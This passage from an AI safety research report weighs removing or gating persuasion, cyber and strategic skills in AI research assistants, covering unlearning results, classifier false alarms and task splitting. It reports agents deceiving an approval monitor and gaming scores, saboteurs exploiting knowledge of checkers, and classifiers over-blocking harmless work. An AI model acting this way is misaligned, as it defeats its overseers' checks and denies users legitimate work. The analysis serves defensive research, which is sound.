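The case for separation is therefore strongest for predicting other agents and weakest for comparing actions. Developers might be able to keep an assistant from becoming expert on people, but they can hardly stop it from thinking several steps ahead, because research requires that. Such an assistant would still be dangerous if it learned how its overseers behave, because it could use that knowledge in an otherwise ordinary plan.

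### Removing the facts a strategist would use

A laboratory that cannot remove strategic reasoning could instead remove the facts that reasoning depends on, such as who works there, what reviewers check and how the safeguards work. In the ten-file example, a saboteur who knows which five files the checker reads is never caught, while one who doesn't know is caught half the time. Over five attempts, the second saboteur has about a 3% chance of never being caught.

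There is now some direct evidence that filtering can remove facts of this kind. Kyle O'Brien, Spencer Kitts, Cameron Tice and Alek Westover pretrained language models from scratch with and without information relevant to subversion, such as strategies for subverting oversight and descriptions of the defences against them. The filtered models knew significantly less about subversion but kept their general knowledge of machine learning, which is encouraging because the two subjects are closely related. But a model that knows less about published strategies could still invent its own, so after testing its knowledge, researchers need to test whether it can get sabotage past a monitor.

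A second reason to be selective about this material is that, in work from the same group, models pretrained on text about misaligned AIs became less aligned, while synthetic text about well-behaved AIs made them more aligned. But a model that has never read about cheating on a training task may be worse at recognising it, in its own work or another model's.

In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger suggests combining filtering with model variants for different jobs. Developers would train a minimal base model without the specialised knowledge, then add ability in chosen domains. But even if such a model could not infer the facts of its own situation, it could read many of them in the laboratory's code when used as the laboratory's research assistant.

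| Fact | Where the assistant would meet it | Could the laboratory withhold it? |
|---|---|---|
| How monitors usually work | Published papers | Only by restricting what it reads |
| This laboratory's monitor settings | Configuration files | Yes, by keeping them in a separate code repository |
| Who reviews its work, and how carefully | Comments on code, records of past changes | Partly, by replacing names and hiding the comments |
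| Which actions need approval | Its own blocked requests | No |

Pretraining would usually teach only the first fact in the table. The others are mostly private and may change from week to week, so the assistant would learn them on the job even if someone had filtered its training data. For these facts, restricting the assistant's access matters more than changing its weights.

How quickly the assistant learns them depends on how much it reads and remembers. Suppose it opens 200 files a day and one file in a thousand describes a safeguard. Over 20 working days, the chance that it sees at least one such file is

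$$1 - 0.999^{4000} \approx 98\%$$

If the research assistant keeps notes, it will almost certainly have the information about the safeguard code by the end of the month. If it starts each day with no memory of the day before, it has about an 18% chance of seeing a file that describes the code on any given day. Moving most of the code elsewhere, so that only one file in 20,000 describes it, reduces the monthly chance to 18% and the daily chance to 1%.

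O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can use removed information once it is in the prompt, so filtering alone would fail as soon as the assistant opened a file containing that information. Separate repositories and fresh starts limit how often this happens and how long the information remains available. But an assistant that starts fresh each day has to reread its project before continuing, and it cannot help fix monitoring code that it isn't allowed to see.

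Training could make the information permanent. If the laboratory trained its next assistant on records of the current one's work, the new model would start with whatever those records contained about staff and safeguards. Later models will also learn more from public sources. For instance, accounts of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face are likely to enter future training data unless developers filter them out.

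### Splitting a project among narrow systems

A laboratory could also divide the work so that no system plans the whole project. In the interpretability example, one system would collect statements, another would train probes, and a third would switch off parts of the network. Each would receive a short task and a definition of success, as in Carlsmith's suggestion that assistants work toward near-term goals.

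How much this helps depends on how the laboratory makes the narrow systems. If it gives one model different instructions, each copy still has the full skill and only lacks information about the rest of the project. Copies of one model may also reason alike, so they could coordinate without exchanging messages, for example if each separately decided to make a safety test look slightly better. Models that are narrow in their weights, for example because each has different GRAM modules, would be harder to turn into strategists, but the laboratory would have to build and test each one.

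Somebody still has to choose the tasks. The safest planner is a human researcher, who already does this work. If planning takes her three hours a week for each project, she could plan 13 projects in a 40-hour week, a large improvement on running one or two. But if the assistants could carry out hundreds, her time would limit the laboratory's output, and her employer would be tempted to automate the planning.

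Routine work can follow a fixed plan. To test one probe on 50 models, a laboratory needs only a script that assigns the same tasks for each model. But research projects often change direction after a surprising result, and the script provides no way to tell whether the probe was a bad idea.

The remaining option is a separate AI planner. Cicero, a 2022 system that reached human-level play at Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, worked roughly this way. Liu and colleagues note that it joined a language model to a separate strategic planning algorithm. The language model, which talked to the other players, did not have to do all the strategy. But Diplomacy has fixed rules and a known set of legal moves, which makes it far easier to hand over to an algorithm than a research project, where the planner has to generate the possible moves itself.

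A laboratory's planner would probably have to be a language model with broad knowledge of the field. The laboratory could deny it tools, send its plans through a person, and tell it nothing about who reviews the work. The planner would then be working in something close to a world that does not react to it. Soares's warning about harmful plans would still apply, and the planner would gradually learn about its reviewers from which proposals came back changed. Starting a new planner for each project would slow this down, but the laboratory would lose what the old one had learned about the research.

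Dividing the work therefore concentrates the strategic risk in the planner, where people can watch it more closely. This works best when the planner's output is short and simple enough for a reviewer to understand. A reviewer can easily follow a list of eight tasks for a month's work, but might not be able to follow a plan for hundreds of linked experiments. Approving that plan without following its reasoning would mean trusting the planner's motives again.

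## How much research ability is lost along with the removed skill?

Developers who test a removal method usually report that the model kept its general performance, meaning its average score on a broad benchmark barely fell. But the average can stay high even when scores in a few subjects drop sharply. These tend to be the subjects closest to the removed skill, and a researcher may depend on them.

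### What an average hides

Suppose a benchmark covers 50 subjects equally, and a model scores 70% in each. Unlearning hacking halves its scores in computer security and systems programming and leaves the other 48 subjects alone. The new average is

$$\frac{48 \times 70 + 2 \times 35}{50} = 68.6\%$$

The developer can truthfully report a loss of 1.4 points. But if a researcher uses the model to build sealed-off test environments, perhaps 40% of her questions fall in the two subjects that the removal damaged. Her score then drops 14 points, from 70% to 56%, which is ten times the reported loss.

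Li and colleagues published scores for individual MMLU subjects before and after they used RMU to unlearn hazardous biology and security.

| Subject | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of MMLU | 58.1% → 57.1% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 68.2% → 67.1% |
| College biology | 68.1% → 63.2% | 88.9% → 84.0% | 82.6% → 81.3% |
| Virology | 52.4% → 25.9% | 57.2% → 22.3% | 50.0% → 34.3% |
| College computer science | 50.0% → 49.0% | 63.0% → 57.0% | 64.0% → 67.0% |
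| Computer security | 65.0% → 45.0% | 84.0% → 46.0% | 80.0% → 58.0% |

Overall scores fell by one or two points, while scores in virology and computer security fell by 16 to 38. Guessing gets 25% on these questions, so two of the models lost practically all their virology knowledge. Yi-34B also lost nearly two thirds of the computer security it knew beyond guessing. Scores in broader subjects fell much less, so an assistant treated this way could probably still write code but might not know how to secure it.

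Li and colleagues wanted to keep introductory knowledge, such as the fact that ransomware is a type of malware. They had collected harmless text on operating systems and systems programming to protect neighbouring subjects during unlearning. They used Wikipedia text instead, because RMU worked better when the retain set was unlike the forget set and the model could not relearn the removed material from it. Łucki and colleagues later showed that such relearning was a real danger by restoring most of the hazardous biology with ten examples of ordinary biology. With RMU, protecting the subjects a researcher needs can therefore weaken the removal.

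The damage depends on how much the removed subject has in common with the one being kept. In a separate experiment on Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues unlearned law, physics and economics in turn, and each time measured the model's performance on a neighbouring subject that they wanted to keep.

| Unlearned subject | Neighbouring subject | Neighbour's score | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Jurisprudence | 71.3% → 37.0% | 58.6% → 54.5% |
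| Physics | Mathematics | 34.6% → 29.2% | 58.6% → 57.1% |
| Economics | Econometrics | 45.6% → 41.2% | 58.6% → 55.0% |

The model's mathematics score started less than ten points above guessing, and the model lost more than half of that margin. If planning an experiment and planning against an opponent are as closely related as law and jurisprudence, unlearning strategy could greatly reduce research ability.

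Multiple-choice scores can also miss damage to a model's ability to write. After unlearning with SCRUB, an older method, Zephyr-7B still scored 51.2% on MMLU and 62% on computer security, but its score on a conversation test fell from 7.33 to 1.43. With RMU, that score fell only to 7.10. The SCRUB model could barely hold a conversation, which would make it useless as an assistant.

Li and colleagues did not try to make models unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. They also think unlearning suits biology better than cybersecurity. Some biological knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, is mainly useful for attack, whereas most cybersecurity knowledge also helps defenders. For cybersecurity, they suggest combining removal with gating by giving ordinary users the unlearned model and approved users the original.

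*PreUnlearn* (2026) argues that existing tests of unlearning are too coarse to show collateral loss properly. It separates the intended loss from damage within the same field and damage in distant fields. An assistant that unlearns hacking, for example, is meant to lose the ability to write exploits, but it might also get worse at securing a test environment (same field) and analysing experimental results (distant field). The paper also tries to predict the damage before unlearning starts, from features of the forget set, the knowledge to be kept, and how the two interact. A reliable prediction would help a laboratory that wanted several variants of one model, because it could reject a damaging removal without running it.

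### Damage to reasoning

A research assistant does much of its work through long chains of reasoning, which multiple-choice tests measure poorly. The evidence on how unlearning affects this reasoning is recent and contradictory.

*Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) found that conventional unlearning methods are inadequate for models that reason at length before they answer, because such a model may write out the unwanted information in its reasoning even if its final answer looks harmless. The paper introduces R²MU, which extends RMU to act on the reasoning as well, and reports strong results on reasoning benchmarks for two models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

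In later tests, *REDaCT* (2026) found that R²MU models broke down on at least 95% of forget-set prompts, repeating the same tokens in a loop without finishing their reasoning or giving an answer. These prompts cover the material the model is supposed to lose, so the figure does not measure damage to wanted tasks, and a model that fails this way could still be good at mathematics. But this would be a serious fault in a research assistant, which might stall on a security question halfway through an experiment instead of saying that it didn't know and carrying on.

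*Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) directly measured general reasoning in models that handle images as well as text. Every method that changed the weights reduced reasoning ability on every part of the test. R²MU did severe damage, and models treated with it often just repeated words such as "wait". Steering a model's internal signals also harmed its reasoning, but less when the researchers removed the part of the steering that overlapped with signals the model uses to reason.

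That last result fits Sondej and colleagues' explanation for collateral damage, that older unlearning methods mostly change directions shared with ordinary text. It also suggests that more selective methods could lose less. But *REDaCT* and the multimodal paper both propose methods that compete with R²MU, and results from models that handle images may not carry over to text-only assistants. An independent comparison on long programming tasks would be more useful to a laboratory than any of these results.

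### What gating costs

Gating also takes ability away from users, because classifiers block some harmless work. Anthropic measured this on FrontierBench, a set of 74 hard command-line tasks in science and engineering, including physics simulation, formal proofs and speeding up programs on AI chips. Whenever a classifier flagged a call to Fable 5 or Opus 5, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead.

| Model | Calls flagged | Attempts with a flagged call | Score |
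|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 42% | 26% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 4% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | 37.5% |

Most of the flags were probably false alarms, since these are ordinary technical tasks. A rough calculation suggests what they cost Fable 5. Opus 4.8 scored 18.7% by itself. Suppose Fable 5 did no better than that in the 26% of attempts with a flag, and scored $x$ in the rest:

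$$0.26 \times 18.7 + 0.74\,x = 33.7, \quad \text{so } x \approx 39$$

If the flagged tasks were no harder than the others, the classifiers lowered Fable 5's score by about five points, or an eighth. The true figure could be quite different, because Fable 5 did part of the work in many flagged attempts and the classifiers may have flagged unusually hard tasks.

Averages mislead about gating, as they do about unlearning. Anthropic's figure that under 5% of Fable 5 sessions switch to the older model covers all uses. On difficult technical work, which is much closer to what a research assistant does, the classifiers interrupted about one attempt in four. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* found that the cyber and biology filters appeared "quite sensitive".

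Material the model reads can also trigger the classifiers. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* explains that Opus 5's safeguards check all of this material, including files, search results and the output of connected tools. An assistant could therefore lose access to the stronger model because a security paper turned up in a literature search, even if nobody had asked about hacking.

The drop from 42% to 5% has at least two likely causes. Opus 5's safeguards let anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's blocked. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi also suspects that Anthropic improved the classifiers. He relays the company's claim that they trigger 85% less often than Fable 5's, and attributes part of the difference to Opus 5 being worse at hacking.

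Weakening a skill and restricting access to it can thus work together, because a less dangerous model can have looser restrictions. Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, also lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities. But because it is better at hacking than its predecessor, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and expects its classifiers to keep blocking some harmless requests.

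A laboratory can lift an access restriction for one project, but an assistant whose knowledge of computer security has been removed has to be retrained, which may also restore the hazardous part of that knowledge.

### The gate on AI development

The safeguards that Anthropic built into Fable 5 against frontier model development could hinder research on skill removal. They screen for work on pretraining pipelines, and researchers have to pretrain models to study data filtering and gradient routing.

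Anthropic originally concealed when the safeguards intervened, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, which relays reporting by The Register. The other three gates did not work this way. Concealment is worse for research than an open refusal because a researcher who gets a poor result cannot tell whether the model is bad at the task or a safeguard interfered, and may draw the wrong conclusion about either.

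Anthropic changed the safeguards within two days of the release. They now switch openly to an Opus model, as the other gates do. The company admitted that it had put broad coverage ahead of precision to launch Fable 5 sooner, and promised to make its detection more precise.

Open switching still caused trouble for people who test models. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task. Most evaluators used Fable 5 through its programming interface, where they got an outright refusal unless they had set up a fallback. Alignment researchers who studied Fable 5 itself would have the same difficulty, since some of their data could come from a different model.

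Even without a classifier, a model may also refuse to help with safety research because it was trained to avoid requests that look harmful. For example, a researcher might ask for prompts that could make a model deceive its users, which a criminal might also want. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 refused safety research requests at the lowest rate of any model it had tested, which suggests that developers can reduce the problem through training. However, Anthropic tested the model without Fable 5's extra classifiers, which could still block requests the model would accept.

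### How to measure the loss properly

A direct test would give real alignment projects to versions of one model that differ only in the safeguard:

- the unmodified model;
- the same model with the hazardous skill removed;
- the unmodified model behind classifiers;
- the same model with an equal amount of irrelevant knowledge removed, such as medieval history.

The last version is a control. If it did as badly as the model without the hazardous skill, the removal method would be doing general damage. If it matched the unmodified model, the research must have needed the hazardous skill or something close to it.

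The projects should include complete tasks, such as building a test environment or finding out why a probe fails. Judges should not know which version produced each result, and should record how much human help each result needed. They should report each kind of project separately, because an overall average would hide losses in particular areas, as MMLU's average does.

Real projects are expensive, and the number required depends heavily on how small a loss the laboratory wants to detect. If one version completes a share $p_1$ of its projects and another completes $p_2$, a standard approximation for the number each version must attempt is

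$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

A laboratory would need to test each version of the assistant on about 94 projects to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 60% to 40% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 60% to 55% would take about 1,500 projects per version. Giving every version the same projects would reduce these numbers. A laboratory could therefore find out with fairly few projects whether removal severely weakens its assistant, but it would probably have to use shorter tasks to detect a modest loss.

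The main removal experiments mostly tested models with multiple-choice questions or text prediction, which don't measure how much worse a model would be at a research project.

Moonshot AI has come closest to having the models needed to measure this loss, and could give the filtered and unfiltered versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro the same research projects. But its filter seems to have removed little hacking skill, so even if the filtered version did about as well as the unfiltered one, we would learn little about how much research ability is lost in a thorough removal.

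## Which alignment research needs persuasion, cyber or strategic skill?

The tasks in recent projects give some idea of which research would suffer most if an assistant lost a hazardous skill, even without a direct measurement of the loss.

The table rates how much ten kinds of alignment research need each skill. The ratings are this report's own judgement, and a specialist might reasonably move a row. "Low" means that an assistant without the skill could do nearly all of the work, "medium" that it would need help with some tasks, and "high" that the skill is central. Strategy here means planning around people or systems that react, so deciding which experiment to run first doesn't count. The rows are ordered from least to most total need, counting a medium as one point and a high as two.

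| Kind of research | Persuasion | Cyber | Strategy | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theory and formal proof | Low | Low | Low | A proof is valid or not, whoever presents it |
| Training methods against known failures | Low | Low | Low | Benchmarks measure whether a method works |
| Oversight methods that a computer can score | Low | Low | Low | Researchers already have the right answers |
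| Interpretability | Low | Low | Low | Most experiments study a network that doesn't react |
| Building deliberately misaligned models | Medium | Low | Medium | Somebody has to supply examples of deception |
| Oversight methods that use human judges | High | Low | Medium | Testing the judges takes convincing wrong answers |
| Securing model weights and test environments | Low | High | Medium | Defenders must find flaws before intruders do |
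| Conceptual work on how AI might seek power | Medium | Medium | High | The subject is how an AI could outmanoeuvre people |
| Governance advice | High | Low | High | Rivals react to a policy, and leaders must accept it |
| Red-teaming and dangerous-capability tests | Medium | High | High | Testers are often looking for these very skills |

### Research with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train bad behaviour out of small open models. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each of ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, wrote the code, trained the model for about half an hour and received its scores on several benchmarks. For all ten failures, the top-scoring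 method also improved results on a benchmark the agents hadn't been told about.

The work required reading, programming, building training data and interpreting scores, but not breaking into anything. The agents needed some knowledge of attacks because the jailbreak benchmarks disguised harmful requests in three ways. An assistant that could not recognise a jailbreak would probably have struggled with the jailbreak failure, but its work on the other nine failures would have been largely unaffected.

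The agents sometimes tried to persuade, but they did it to cheat. A monitor, also built on Opus 4.8, had to approve each method's code before training. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in eight of those the agent tried to mislead the monitor about a forbidden plan. None of the eight reached the top three on its leaderboard, so making the agents less persuasive would have done this project little harm. They would still have cheated, since in 26 cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which requires no persuasion.

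Another result suggests that such an assistant could work offline. In single runs on sycophancy, cutting off the internet made no detectable difference, but taking away the survey of earlier research reduced the improvement from 29.4% to 20.7% of what was possible. A laboratory could therefore give its assistants a prepared survey and no web access, which would stop them from looking up a removed skill online.

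*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) automated similar work on sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) applied the approach to oversight. Its agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments, which resembles people supervising an AI more capable than they are. The score was 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it did as well as a model trained on the right answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, and the task didn't require them to persuade anyone.

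Mathematical theory is similar because a reader or a computer can check each step. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* classes proving a result as a "crisp" task, one with clear criteria for success. Some theory, such as *Prover-Estimator Debate* by Brown-Cohen and Irving, is about opponents. It presents an oversight protocol and is listed in Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. A proof about debate has to cover whatever a dishonest debater might do, but an assistant can reason about all possible moves without being able to predict what a particular person would do. People would still have to judge whether the proof's assumptions fit real debaters.

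### What the agents lacked in open-ended research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent on work that has no score to improve. They gave an agent running Opus 4.8 the central question of each of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use, and the papers' authors graded the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, which is close to interpretability. The other was about detecting when the data in a table has changed in character.

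The agents did all the engineering, including repairing their computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. The researchers still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Knowing that an AI had written the papers may have made them harsher, but they gave specific reasons, such as hand-picked data and conclusions that did not follow from the evidence.

None of the three hazardous skills would have fixed these faults. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas after small tests, and when AI reviewers criticised the drafts, they added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They also left more than half of their model budgets unspent. The agents needed to plan their research better, which doesn't require skill at outwitting an opponent. A removal method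 that also damaged ordinary planning would therefore make assistants worse at something they already do badly.

Two smaller faults suggest that removing too much would be a mistake. One author called the agent's paper "dense and heavily hedged". These agents needed to explain their work better, and crudely removing persuasion could make their explanations worse. In one run the agent also saved an access token, which works like a password, in the project's code repository. An assistant needs enough security knowledge to avoid mistakes like this, even where the table marks cyber skill as low.

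A larger experiment later in 2026 found a similar pattern. According to *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a Russian news report, nearly a thousand agents produced 936 studies in 12 weeks, while people chose the general directions. Two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' papers with recent human preprints. They rated the agents' papers higher for experimental rigour (9.02 out of 10 versus 7.00) but lower for novelty (7.05 versus 7.45). AI judges may share the agents' blind spots, so the high marks for rigour are less convincing than the rejections by human experts.

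These findings may soon be out of date. Thezvi's *AI #193* reports that Anthropic has told prospective investors that AI may "imminently" speed up progress enough to meet the company's definition of dramatic acceleration.

Interpretability is rated as needing little persuasion, cyber or strategic skill because much of it consists of measurable experiments. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* describes researchers using simple tools, such as probes and steering, for aims that include detecting hidden goals, and checking those tools on stand-in tasks. The rating for strategic skill would rise to medium if the models being studied recognised such tests and changed their behaviour.

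### Research with an opponent

Researchers build misaligned models to test whether their methods can detect or correct them. Some of this work is ordinary fine-tuning. For example, training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely, though the personas agent found that training on the misaligned style alone did not have this effect. A model that pursues a long, concealed plan would be harder to build, because somebody has to devise the plan. If an assistant built one, the laboratory would have a second model with skills the assistant lacks, and would have to keep the assistant from consulting it.

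Research on human judges needs a persuasive assistant when it tests whether debate, or a new review procedure, protects people from wrong answers. If the assistant that writes the wrong answers argues badly, the judges will reject them and the procedure will look safer than it is. In the 2024 experiment on RLHF, people made more mistakes once training had made the model's wrong answers more convincing.

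Security work depends on cyber skill in the same way. Thezvi's *AI #192* reports that testers recently got into Anthropic's Slack, its internal chat system, through flaws in other firms' software. Defenders have to find such routes before attackers do. An assistant without cyber skill would be unlikely to find them, or to notice an error like the one in the router of AISI's Zero Energy network.

Red-teaming is at the bottom of the table, but some of it is safe to hand over. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a project that searches for categories of user query that make a model act out of character, which takes little hacking or scheming. Running a finished test can also be simple, since on Zero Energy a tester only has to see whether the model gained control of the research systems. Designing the test is much harder. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis and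 colleagues point out that testers must choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the environment and how to interpret what the model does. They imagine an agent naming a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested. To avoid such mistakes, the designer has to anticipate what that model will notice and infer.

Conceptual work on power seeking is largely strategic thinking. Carlsmith's list of ways a scheming AI could undermine research is one example. Roger would let assistants for such work keep their knowledge of takeover strategies. Governance advice also requires predicting how others will respond. The problems in Wei Dai's *Problems I've tried to legibilize* include the difficulty of winning an AI race while taking safety precautions, and the likelihood that attack will be easier than defence. He wants decision-makers to understand these problems,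 so the work also involves persuasion.

### Dividing the work

A laboratory could give the work in the first four rows, and the routine parts of the other rows, to disarmed assistants, which lack the three hazardous skills. Human researchers or a full model with all three skills would do the rest. The laboratory would put tighter controls on the full model, for instance by letting only a few people use it, keeping it off the internet and the laboratory's ordinary machines, and having a person read everything it produces.

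The two systems would need a way to cooperate without the assistant learning what the full model knows. Chen and colleagues' experiment suggests one way to do this. Their agents knew the names of most of the benchmarks but never saw a test question. A separate evaluator ran the tests and returned the scores, and the operating system blocked the agents from accessing the hidden test data.

Suppose a laboratory wants a monitor that catches sabotaged code. The full model writes 200 examples of sabotage and a person checks them. Disarmed assistants train different versions of the monitor, and the evaluator reports that the best one caught 162 of the 200, or 81%. The assistants learn which training method worked without reading any of the sabotage. But they can't see what the 38 missed examples had in common, so they will improve the monitor more slowly. A person could describe the misses in general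 terms, but that would reveal a little about what gets past the monitor.

This arrangement still requires some trust in the full model. If it were misaligned, it could write examples that are easy to catch and leave out the tricks it would use itself. Human researchers would have to add their own examples, perhaps with help from a different company's model. Anthropic has found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, so a laboratory should test the combined system as well as its parts.

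### Is the safe research the research that matters?

An assistant without these skills might speed up the research that alignment least depends on. Wei Dai gives a strong version of this objection in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can readily see and understand it. He argues that they are unlikely to allow an AI's release while such a problem is unsolved, so solving it hastens the release and leaves less time for the problems they overlook. Work on highly legible problems would therefore have little value and might do harm. The failures that Chen and colleagues' agents reduced are fairly legible, since each already had public benchmarks.

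Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can do nothing about a failure that nobody has learned to measure, and that some failures may appear only when a model works for days, which makes experiments slow. The agents could therefore succeed on known failures while making little progress on new ones.

Alignment research also involves judging what all the results mean together. Suppose five tests each miss a scheming model 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is $0.2^5$, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five have the same blind spot, the chance is 1 in 5. Bowkis and colleagues consider this kind of judgement one of the hardest parts of alignment to check, and they expect research by copies of one model to share more blind spots than human research does. A disarmed assistant could run the five tests, but working out whether a schemer could pass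 all of them for the same reason takes strategic thought.

Much of the field already works on problems that suit an assistant without persuasion, cyber or strategic skills. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people in some sense work on improving current models by adjusting their outputs. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* lists 24 research agendas on the difficulty of specifying human values but only six on an AI's incentive to resist correction.

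Wen and colleagues reply that human time is the scarce resource. A researcher who spends an hour on a well-specified problem can't spend it on vaguer and riskier ideas, which most need human judgement. Suppose she works 40 hours a week, 24 of them on measurable problems. If assistants take over that work and she needs six hours to check it, she has 34 hours for everything else instead of 16, or about twice as many. If measurable problems had taken only eight hours and checking took two, her time for everything else would rise from 32 hours to 38, or by 19%. The reply is therefore strongest for researchers who spend most of their time on work that a computer could score.

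Work on easier problems can also help solve harder ones. Dai himself mentions alignment researcher Paul Christiano's argument that aligning current models may build the knowledge needed to align much stronger ones. Carlsmith expects automated empirical research to improve methods for evaluating AI work, including methods for detecting scheming. A commenter on Dai's post questions his premise that leaders would wait for legible problems to be solved. The commenter points out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after a scandal over its chatbot Grok. If leaders will release AI systems before these problems are solved, fixing the known failures first is clearly useful.

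The size of the benefit depends on whether the assistants' methods work outside the experiments that produced them. When Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. A Claude Sonnet 5 agent did better in Chen and colleagues' early trial on an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. It used about 2,400 training examples to bring the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. Both scores cover only the ten failures people had already identified.
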